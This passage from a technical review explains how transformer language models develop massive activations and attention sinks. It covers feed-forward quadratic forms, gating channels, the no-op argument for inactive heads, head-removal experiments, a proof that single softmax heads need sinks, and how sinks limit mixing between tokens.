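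Oh and colleagues then kept the five rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices. Accuracy fell only to 71.0 percent. The five rows therefore seem to provide almost everything that this layer's feed-forward block contributes to these tests. The result is weaker in Llama 3 70B, where keeping only five rows lowered accuracy from 80.1 to 59.4 percent.

The abrupt jump is common but not universal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that it happens at a single layer in models of several families and sizes, and attributes it to the feed-forward block together with the RMSNorm just before it. Chen and colleagues saw abrupt jumps in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a gradual rise in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that massive activations in Pythia-410m and Qwen2 7B build up in more than one stage.

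### The quadratic form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out for Llama 2 7B how the product of two projections lets a feed-forward block turn an input of ordinary size into an output in the thousands. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, and write $D$ for $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Coordinate $k$ of the block's output is then

$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h).$$

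Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that, for tokens with massive activations in this model, SiLU barely changes the vector as a whole. Replacing $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ gives

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

This is a quadratic form, in which every term contains the input twice. Its value depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, because a number equals its own transpose. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so

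$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2.$$

For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than the others, and the sum reduces to the term for its eigenvector $s_\star$. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, if the learned gains are counted as part of the weight matrices that follow. With $\theta$ as the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s_\star$, the dot product is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, and therefore

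$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$ in this last step, but the square is missing, so it does not follow from the line before. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a cosine of 0.5, the correct expression equals $1{,}024\lambda_\star$, while the printed one equals $32\lambda_\star$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda_\star$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 therefore gets about a thousand times the average output, even though its normalized vector is not longer than the others.

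The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units of the block for which $D_{ki}$ is unusually large and the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. The product of the two projections is then nearly the square of one projection, so it responds to only one direction.

All the coordinates with massive activations in a model have nearly the same $s_\star$, which explains several of their properties. They become large together because the same input direction triggers them all. They keep nearly fixed ratios because $d\cos^2\theta$ is a common factor and only $\lambda_\star$ differs. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the average of the second value is −0.59 times that of the first. Their signs are fixed because $d\cos^2\theta$ cannot be negative, so each value takes the sign of its $\lambda_\star$. Few tokens carry massive activations because few have vectors that point along $s_\star$.

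### A single gating channel

SiLU can be approximately replaced with the identity for first tokens in Llama 2 7B, but not in the other five models tested by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They compared the vector before and after SiLU and found a cosine similarity of 0.97 in Llama 2 7B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Mao and colleagues looked instead at the input to the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the first token's normalized vector stood out. In an example with five random tokens, it was 8.8 on the first token, and no other coordinate of that token reached 2. On the other four tokens, it lay between −0.8 and 1.1. They call this coordinate the massive activation gating channel.

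To test whether this coordinate triggers massive activations, they generated random input vectors with a few large values and moved the largest value into coordinate 894. The block then produced massive activations, but it produced none when they moved the same value into coordinate 0 or 1742. Since the inputs were random, the response comes from the block's weights rather than from anything in a text.

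Their proof does not need SiLU to act as the identity. If coordinate $c$ has a very large value $x$, the sign of $g_{jc}$ decides whether SiLU passes the input of hidden unit $j$ almost unchanged or reduces it to nearly zero. The remaining units each contribute a product of two terms that grow with $x$, so for large positive $x$

$$F(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{jc}>0} g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,D_{:j},$$

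where $D_{:j}$ is the column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ that belongs to unit $j$. The output is again quadratic. In Llama 3.2 1B, one unit dominates the sum almost completely, and its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ has a few very large entries in the coordinates where massive activations occur. In the five other models, two or three such columns share the work. In three of the six models, the trigger is a strongly negative value instead of a positive one.

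The two accounts are compatible if the direction $s_\star$ lies mainly along one coordinate axis. The second covers more models, but it is exact only in the limit of large $x$, and it does not explain why training selects a particular coordinate.

It may also overstate how much depends on that coordinate. Mao and colleagues changed its value on the first token of ten sentences and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upward, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. A large value in coordinate 894 can trigger massive activations, but the sink does not need a large value there to reach full strength. The remaining 0.46 is partly due to the short texts, since evenly spread attention over ten tokens would give the first one 0.29.

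### Why almost any first token triggers them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position and checked whether it developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, all but 113 of 32,000 tokens did. The share ranged from 98.4 percent in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.9 percent in two Qwen3 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that hardly occur in the training data, and their embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. Tokens that developed massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

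Each early attention block applies a fixed linear map to the first token, and training can adjust this map to turn the token's vector toward $s_\star$. Later tokens have no such fixed map, because what they receive through attention varies with the text.

The map is fixed, but it sends different embeddings to different vectors, so the weights must have learned to move nearly all embeddings in the same direction. They don't have to do so precisely, because with 4,096 coordinates a cosine of 0.3 already gives about 370 times the typical output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of these tokens still differed from one another just before the block that writes the massive activations, but pointed in almost the same direction after it.

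Periods and line breaks can reach the same state in a different way. Their embeddings are closely aligned with the learned gains of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually large. In many early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself and takes in little from the preceding text. It therefore behaves almost like a first token, and the same linear map turns it toward $s_\star$.

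Mistral 7B, which was not in the vocabulary test, differs in that a token does not get massive activations just by being first. Oh and colleagues found that, without a BOS token, the model's massive activations appeared on the first period instead of the first token. With a BOS token in front, they appeared on that token and disappeared from the period. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that Mistral 7B loses nearly all of its first-token sink without a BOS token.

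### From extreme values to a sink

Normalization gives tokens with these large values nearly the same vector. Suppose that two tokens have the residual streams (1000, 2, −1, 1) and (1000, −3, 5, 0). The root mean square is about 500 for both. After RMSNorm with gains of 1, they become roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.002) and (2, −0.006, 0.01, 0), which are both practically (2, 0, 0, 0).

In any head, both tokens then have a key that is about twice the first column of the key matrix. The key is therefore nearly the same for both tokens and across texts, so training can easily adjust the queries to match it.

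In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations occur in two coordinates, with average values of 2,557 and −1,507. RMSNorm scales these to about 55 and −33 before the learned gains are applied, while an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations typically occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. The queries of other tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to ordinary keys only in heads with a sink. A massive activation therefore provides a stable key to attend to, but whether a head attends to it depends on that head's queries.

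The resulting scores do not have to be high in absolute terms. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after massive activations appeared in Llama 2 7B, scores for the tokens that carried them were slightly positive, while scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative. The difference was large enough to give the tokens with massive activations most of the attention.

The value vectors are nearly constant for the same reason as the keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the model the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and split each token's attention output into two parts, one from "Summer" and the first period and the other from all other tokens. The first part was almost identical for every token, and similar in other texts. Attention to a sink thus adds a roughly constant vector to the head's output, so they describe massive activations as a way to create biases in attention.

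If massive activations act as biases, a model with such biases built in should not need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. A GPT-2 with a learnable sink token at the start of each text still had them. This supports the bias explanation for GPT-2, but Owen and colleagues found that the same change did not prevent massive activations in some other models.

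### Which comes first, and what happens without them

If massive activations cause sinks, they should appear in the same layer as the sinks or an earlier one. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared the layer where the largest residual value on the BOS token jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The jump in residual value came two layers earlier in GPT-2 small, one layer earlier in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama 3 8B. These results are consistent with massive activations causing sinks, but a third factor could produce both.

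*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that, in Llama 3 8B, removing what the feed-forward block adds to the BOS token at the point where massive activations arise kept the sink rate at zero in all layers.

Li removed the values differently, holding the three coordinates with massive activations at zero or at their median, on all tokens and after every layer. The table shows the loss and the average attention weight on the BOS token.

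| Model | BOS attention before | BOS attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

All three models depend heavily on these coordinates, since doing the same to three random ones raised the loss by at most 0.18, but only Llama lost its sink. Li concludes that Llama creates its sink through only three coordinates, while GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, create theirs elsewhere. The test used only eight texts.

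The intervention on Llama may also have been less precise than Li suggests. If each token in the 128-token texts spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the BOS token would receive an average weight of 0.042, and the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how spread out they are, would average 3.88. After the intervention, the measured values were 0.049 and 3.84. If these are averages over all positions, the intervention made attention almost completely even, which removed far more than the sink. The loss of 14.1 also suggests broader damage, because it is worse than the 11.8 that guessing at random among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would give.

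The GPT-2 result appears to conflict with one from Ran-Milo and colleagues. They zeroed the three columns of the key matrices that read the coordinates with massive activations, without changing the residual stream. This weakened GPT-2's sink, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect.

Normalization could explain the difference. Take the vector (1000, 2, −1, 1) again. RMSNorm shrinks the last three coordinates to nearly zero, so if the key matrix ignores the first coordinate, the key is nearly zero too. If the first coordinate is instead set to zero in the stream, before normalization, the vector is (0, 2, −1, 1). RMSNorm turns this into about (0, 1.6, −0.8, 0.8), and the key is no longer close to zero. In GPT-2, the remaining coordinates include the learned vector for the first position, which could be enough to attract attention, whereas Llama has no such vector.

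On this reading, GPT-2 normally uses its massive activations to form the sink but can mark the first token another way when they are missing. Sinks do not generally require massive activations, since models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with additional normalization kept their sinks while their largest activations shrank to a fraction of the usual size.

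## Heads that do nothing: the argument from softmax

Massive activations help explain how a model builds a sink, but not why training would favor one. One explanation is that sinks let attention heads do nothing. Many heads are useful only on some inputs, but softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one on every input. When a head isn't useful, it can put most of that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that its output is also close to zero. If all three premises hold, a model with such a token should predict text better than one without it, so training should produce one.

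### How much a sink reduces the output

Suppose a head reads from 99 ordinary tokens with a score of 0 and from a sink with a score of 8 and a value vector of zero. The sink's attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+99}\approx\frac{2981}{3080}\approx 0.97.$$

The other 99 tokens share the remaining 3 percent equally. The head still outputs the average of their value vectors, but scaled to about 3 percent of the length it would have without the sink.

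The effect weakens as the text gets longer. With 999 ordinary tokens, the same sink gets only about 75 percent of the attention, and the output keeps 25 percent of its length. To restore the sink's share to 97 percent, its score would have to rise to about 10.3, because every tenfold increase in the number of tokens raises the required score by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Scores cannot grow without limit, so Barbero and colleagues expect any head that switches sharply between tokens to lose its sharpness once texts are long enough.

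Softmax also never produces a weight of exactly zero. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), an early statement of the no-op argument, proposes that training therefore keeps pushing the inputs of softmax higher to bring weights closer to zero, and that this causes extreme values elsewhere in the network.

The value vector of a sink has to be small if the head is to do nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved this for a head that gives a sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ and has an output no longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

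$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The sink contributes a vector of length at least $(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert$, and the other tokens together can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of that length. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.03 and the longest value vector has length 1, the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.06.

### Heads that switch on and off

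The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the BOS token unless an apostrophe has just occurred, which fits the argument's premises well. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an if-else statement whose default is an "approximate no-op".

That head switches from one token to the next, while others switch with the kind of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found one in Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting both from zero). It attends to many different tokens on GitHub code, but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. They call the head active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. Many other heads in the model also change with context, though the conditions are harder to interpret.

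Guo and colleagues reproduced the switch in a task simple enough to analyze, which they call Bigram-Backcopy. Each text starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's works. But the character after a "t", "e" or space copies the one before it, so "ht" is followed by "h". A feed-forward block can handle the random characters alone because it needs only the current character, but copying requires attention to the previous one.

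In a one-layer transformer trained on this task, the single head attended to the previous character at "t", "e" and spaces. At all other characters, it attended mostly to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect predictions of the random characters.

### Why training would produce a sink

In the toy model, both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after 1,000 training steps, but attention to the BOS token kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long afterward. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. Unneeded attention does little harm when it goes to a token with a small value vector, so training raises that token's attention score. The more attention the token gets, the more its value vector disturbs the predictions, so training shrinks that vector further.

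They derived the rates for a simplified version of the model. If the sink's value vector is small and constant, its score $\alpha$ changes at a rate proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, which gives

$$\alpha(t)\approx\tfrac12\log t.$$

On this curve, the score keeps rising indefinitely, but ten times as much training adds only about 1.15. The trained toy model's score followed the curve roughly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then rose faster before leveling off around step 100,000.

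Guo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a full-size model, OLMo 7B. They tested checkpoints from throughout its training with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, attention to the first token and the period rose quickly to between 90 and 100 percent. These tokens' value vectors then shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their scores rose. Mutual reinforcement predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one layer and one short text.

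The theory also allows stable solutions without a sink. If the BOS token's value vector exactly cancelled the combined contribution of the other tokens, BOS would not need a high score. Guo and colleagues observe that trained models tend to end up with a high score anyway, probably because the derivation assumes each character occurs equally often in every text. When the counts vary, a fixed vector cannot cancel the changing contribution, so the head has to give the other tokens little weight.

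An experiment with random inputs supports this. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed hyperplane and to copy all other tokens. In the runs they tested, the head learned a sink with a value vector near zero instead of making ordinary value vectors cancel.

Softmax is essential to this process. Guo and colleagues replaced it in the toy model with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to 1. The model then learned the task within 200 steps and never formed a sink.

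### Removing heads that attend to the sink

If a head does nothing while it attends to a sink, removing the head should be harmless, even though removing the sink can ruin the model. The layer loses only a contribution that was close to zero.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by permanently removing the heads that gave the BOS token the most attention, as measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The first and last layers were left alone. The table shows the results of removing 12.5 percent of heads. Accuracy is an average over eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and the last column shows results on school mathematics problems.

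| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.2 → 11.3 | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 → 11.2 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.3 → 19.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen3 4B lost most of its ability to solve mathematics problems. The no-op argument could explain both results. A head that is dormant on multiple-choice questions may be active in a calculation, just as the code head in Llama 2 7B would look useless if tested only on Wikipedia. Alternatively, small errors may accumulate over the many steps of a written solution. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

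In Llama 3.1 8B, selecting heads by the size of their weights and inputs raised perplexity only to 8.5, although accuracy fell further, to 64.7 percent. Heads with strong sinks are therefore not always the ones that matter least for predicting ordinary text.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for the measure that best identifies inactive heads. In 14 models, they selected heads to switch off separately for each input and tested how many they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 percent of the original. On average, they could remove 4.6 percent of heads when they selected them by attention to the first token, and 12.2 percent when they used the best of eleven other measures for each model. The most reliable measure was the norm of a head's output relative to those of other heads in the same layer.

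The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, because the best of eleven measures will often beat a single one by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, where the figures were 1.5 and 19.5 percent. On MMLU, only 15 percent of that model's heads gave the first token more than 7.7 percent of their attention, so it had few strong first-token sinks. A head can also be inactive without a sink at the first token, because it can produce a small output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

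Most heads with a sink are not inactive, either. Even with the best measure, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, although Peng and colleagues counted a first-token sink in 94 percent of the model's heads. The removal test used longer texts, which would lower the sink rate, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Most of these heads seem to attend heavily to the sink but still contribute something useful at some tokens. That fits the premise that heads are useful only on some inputs, but it means that the sink rate is a poor estimate of how many heads a model could do without.

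### What a sink writes

The value vectors of real sinks are small but not zero, so a head that attends to one still adds a small vector to the residual stream. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, suggests that this addition interferes little with the prediction of the next token.

The suggestion is based on the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. Some directions in the stream affect these scores strongly and others hardly at all. Cancedda used a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by strength, and called the weakest 5 percent "dark" (256 of 5,120 in Llama 2 13B). The feed-forward block of the fourth layer, which also writes the model's massive activations, adds a very long vector to the BOS token that lies almost entirely in the dark directions. This vector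 stays in the token's residual stream until the last few layers.

In Cancedda's tests on 405 English texts, removing the dark directions from the BOS token alone clearly raised the loss, but swapping the dark parts of tokens between texts had no comparable effect. The swap changes every token except the BOS token, whose vectors are the same in all texts, so the dark directions seem to matter mainly through the sink. When the dark directions were kept, removing another quarter of all directions after the thirteenth layer raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

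When Cancedda removed dark directions, the model generated repetitive fragments. This could mean that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. But the model also repeated itself when Cancedda removed random directions, so the repetition is weak evidence for this. Cancedda also measured what the BOS token holds, not what heads carry from it to other tokens. This is a larger gap in the account, because each head applies its own value and output matrices, which could turn a dark vector into one that affects predictions.

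Some sinks write something the network needs. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. In one version of the image model DINOv2, sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, while many sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length. The researchers then changed the value vectors and measured the effect on the model's final representation of each image patch.

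For sinks with short value vectors, setting the vector to zero had little effect, but blocking attention to the sink or giving it an ordinary token's value vector had a much larger effect, as expected of a no-op. For sinks with normal value vectors, setting the vector to zero changed the final representations substantially. Replacing it with the value vector of a sink from another image changed them much less, which suggests that these heads add nearly the same vector regardless of the image. These vectors resemble the biases that Sun, Chen and colleagues described in Llama 2 7B, and the no-op argument does not explain them.

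### A proof for a single head

The experiments show that models use sinks to keep heads inactive, but they don't show that sinks are necessary for this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single softmax head needs a sink for one kind of task. In this task, the head must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else.

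Each input consists of $L\ge 4$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $n\ge 5$ numbers. Three coordinates mark whether the token is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The others hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, except that the BOS token has zeros there. The trigger is equally likely to be at any position $j$ from 2 to $L$. The correct output at position $i$ is

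$$y^{(i)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)} & \text{if } i=j,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the largest error across all positions in all possible inputs, so a head with a small loss makes only small errors, even on rare inputs.

The first theorem covers a single attention layer with one head, a causal mask and no residual connection. For any $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, any $L\ge4$ and $n\ge5$, and any bounded probability density for the content, there is an $\eta>0$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ has the following property. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs,

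$$\alpha_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{at every position } i\ne j.$$

In other words, as the error approaches zero, the attention weight on the BOS token must approach 1 wherever the correct output is zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Let $V$ be the product of the head's output and value matrices, so that a token $x$ with attention weight $\alpha$ contributes $\alpha Vx$. The BOS token can attend only to itself and its correct output is zero, so its contribution has norm at most $\eta$. An ordinary token in second position must also produce an output near zero, so its contribution to its own output has norm at most $2\eta$. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of the existing ones. From this, Ran-Milo derives that no ordinary token's contribution has norm greater than $4\eta$ at any position before the trigger.

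Suppose that the BOS token's weight stays below $1-\varepsilon$ on a fixed share of inputs, however small the error gets. Some ordinary token $x$ must then receive at least a fixed weight $\gamma$. Since its contribution has length at most $4\eta$, $Vx$ has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. As $\eta$ approaches zero, $V$ therefore shrinks a range of ordinary tokens toward zero.

But the head's output at the trigger must depend on those tokens. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two tokens from this range that differ clearly in one content coordinate, each placed in second position before the same trigger token $t$. The correct outputs are $(x+t)/2$ and $(x'+t)/2$. Because $V$ erases both $x$ and $x'$, the head's two outputs are almost exactly multiples of $Vt$, so they can differ almost only along that direction. There are at least two content coordinates, so at least one does not lie along $Vt$. If $x$ and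 $x'$ differ in that coordinate, at least one output must be wrong by an amount that does not shrink with $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

Ran-Milo first shows that positions after the trigger must place very little attention weight on it, because its value vector has a large norm. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then reduces this case to the previous one.

The contradiction arises because the head must use the same matrix $V$ at the trigger and everywhere else. If the correct output were always zero, $V$ could be zero and the head would not need a sink.

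A companion theorem shows that ReLU attention can solve the task with zero loss and no attention to the BOS token at any non-trigger position. The attention weights are $\max(0,s_{ik})/(i-1)$, where the score $s_{ik}$ is 1 if token $i$ is the trigger and token $k$ is not the BOS token, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each of the $j-1$ relevant tokens gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, so the head computes their average. At all other positions, the weights are zero.

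Ran-Milo trained both kinds of head on texts of 16 tokens. The softmax heads gave the BOS token almost all their attention at every non-trigger position, and the ReLU heads gave it almost none. The sinks formed even though training stopped once the error was below 0.01. For texts of this length and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof guarantees sinks only when the error is about 0.00003 or less.

### Limits of the proof

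The guarantee is much weaker for deep models. For a model with $D$ layers and a sufficiently small loss, Ran-Milo proves only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over inputs where $j\ge3$, $\alpha^{(d)}_{i,1}\ge1-\varepsilon$ for at least one layer $d$ and one position $i$ other than the first token and the trigger. The theorem also assumes layers without the residual connections and feed-forward blocks of a real transformer.

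The proof also requires extreme accuracy. It considers only the second position. If no layer has a sink there, each layer passes on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of that token, so $D$ layers pass on at least $\varepsilon^D$. The contradiction therefore requires an error roughly that small. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 32 layers, this is about $10^{-32}$, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic used in training.

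The one-layer theorem does not extend to layers with two heads, because the heads' outputs can cancel. Suppose that one head's value matrix is the negative of the other's, and that both give the BOS token a value vector of zero. At ordinary positions, both heads spread their attention evenly, so their outputs sum to zero. At the trigger, one head attends evenly to everything except the BOS token and outputs the average of those tokens' value vectors, while the other attends only to the BOS token and outputs zero. This layer can solve the task as accurately as desired, even though no ordinary token gives the BOS token more than an even share of its attention.

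Training does not seem to produce this solution. In Ran-Milo's two-layer models with two heads per layer, which did have residual connections, every head formed a strong sink. In a larger model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention, while others had clear sinks. So for layers with several heads, the evidence that the task leads to sinks comes from training experiments, not from the theorem.

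The task is synthetic, but it resembles the behavior of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B and the code head in Llama 2 7B. It is unknown how many heads in large models have to do the same kind of task. The theorem applies only when a head must output zero, so it cannot explain the sinks in DINOv2 whose value vectors have normal length.

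## Sinks as a limit on mixing between tokens

The no-op argument is about why a single head might benefit from a sink. Barbero and colleagues give a reason that concerns the whole stack of layers. Each attention block mixes the tokens' vectors further, and after many blocks the vectors could become too alike to be useful. On their account, sinks slow this mixing by keeping many heads inactive.

### How repeated averaging makes tokens alike

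Suppose three tokens each hold one number, 10, 12 and 14, and every layer replaces each number with the average of itself and all earlier ones. After one layer the numbers are 10, 11 and 12, and after two they are 10, 10.5 and 11. The differences halve with each layer, so after ten layers the numbers are 10, 10.002 and 10.004.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to mixing paint on a palette, where a brush first makes swirls of different colors and eventually a single color. Researchers who study graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, call it over-smoothing. In transformers it is usually called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. Barbero and colleagues distinguish rank collapse, which comes with depth, from representational collapse, in which the last two tokens of a text become nearly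 indistinguishable as the text before them grows.

Real transformers add the average to what is already in the residual stream instead of replacing it. The three numbers then become 20, 23 and 26 after one layer. The numbers grow, but the differences between them shrink by a quarter per layer relative to their size. The last number starts 40 percent larger than the first and is only about 2 percent larger after ten layers.

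Now suppose the sequence starts with a sink whose value is zero. Every token gives the sink an attention weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over itself and the earlier ordinary tokens. Each layer then adds only a tenth of the average, and after ten layers the last number is still 25 percent larger than the first.

The benefit depends on the sink's value being small. If the sink had a value of 100, one layer would turn the numbers into 101, 103.1 and 105.2, and the last would be 4 percent larger than the first. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens intact. But the next block's input is normalized, which shrinks those differences when the shared vector is large.

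### How far a change in one token can spread

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by sensitivity, meaning how much the final vector of token $j$ changes when the starting vector of token $i$ changes slightly. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}, \qquad \bar\alpha_{ab}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{h}_{ab}+\frac{\delta_{ab}}{H}.$$

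A path lists the token $k_\ell$ that carries the change after each layer, from $k_0=i$ to $k_L=j$. The term $\delta_{ab}$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 otherwise, represents the residual connection. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

In a model with two layers of one head each, three tokens and evenly spread attention, a change in the second token can reach the third by two paths. It can cross in the first layer and stay at the third token through the second layer, which contributes $\tfrac13(1+\tfrac13)\approx0.44$. It can also stay at the second token through the first layer and cross in the second layer, which contributes $(1+\tfrac12)\tfrac13=0.5$. The contributions sum to 0.94. Adding a sink at the front that takes 90 percent of the attention reduces the sum to 0.07.

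How much a sink limits mixing depends on its position. The first token cannot attend to later ones, so no path from an ordinary token runs through it, but a sink later in the text can pass on information from the tokens before it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 often concentrates its attention on punctuation instead of the first token, and such sinks would block fewer paths.

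The bound is loose. If $C$ is 2, the factor $C^L$ exceeds four billion in a 32-layer model. The derivation also makes a strong simplification by treating the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can redirect attention.

Barbero and colleagues infer from the bound that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. This is plausible for larger models. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so for a given token $j$, the path sums from all starting tokens add up to exactly $(H+1/H)^L$, which grows with depth and the number of heads. But this total does not depend on the length of the text and is divided among more tokens in a longer one, so the prediction about length needs separate support. Barbero and colleagues have some, because representational collapse worsens and heads lose sharpness as texts get longer.

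Low sensitivity can also be harmful. Lee uses the same quantity to describe over-squashing, in which one vector has to hold so much information that a relevant token hardly affects it. A sink that prevents too much mixing could also keep tokens from receiving information they need.

### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which keeps the number of tokens the same. They measured how much the vectors changed throughout the model. Without the BOS token, the vectors changed much more, and attention was spread more evenly in the heads they plotted.

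They also asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The final vectors lay further from their average with the BOS token than without it, and this gap widened as the lists grew. But their measure sums the distances over tokens and does not correct for the vectors' norms, so extra tokens or larger norms could explain part of this result.

Removing the BOS token may also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the sink. Mistral 7B would be a better model to test, because without BOS it loses nearly all of its first-token sink but still predicts short texts well. If the effect of changing a word still spread further in Mistral 7B without BOS, the missing sink would be the more likely cause.

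### Whether even attention always makes tokens alike

Attention can also make tokens more different, because a head may subtract the average instead of adding it. For tokens with values 10, 12 and 14, subtracting half the average of each value and those before it gives 5, 6.5 and 8. The last value is then 60 percent larger than the first, up from 40 percent.

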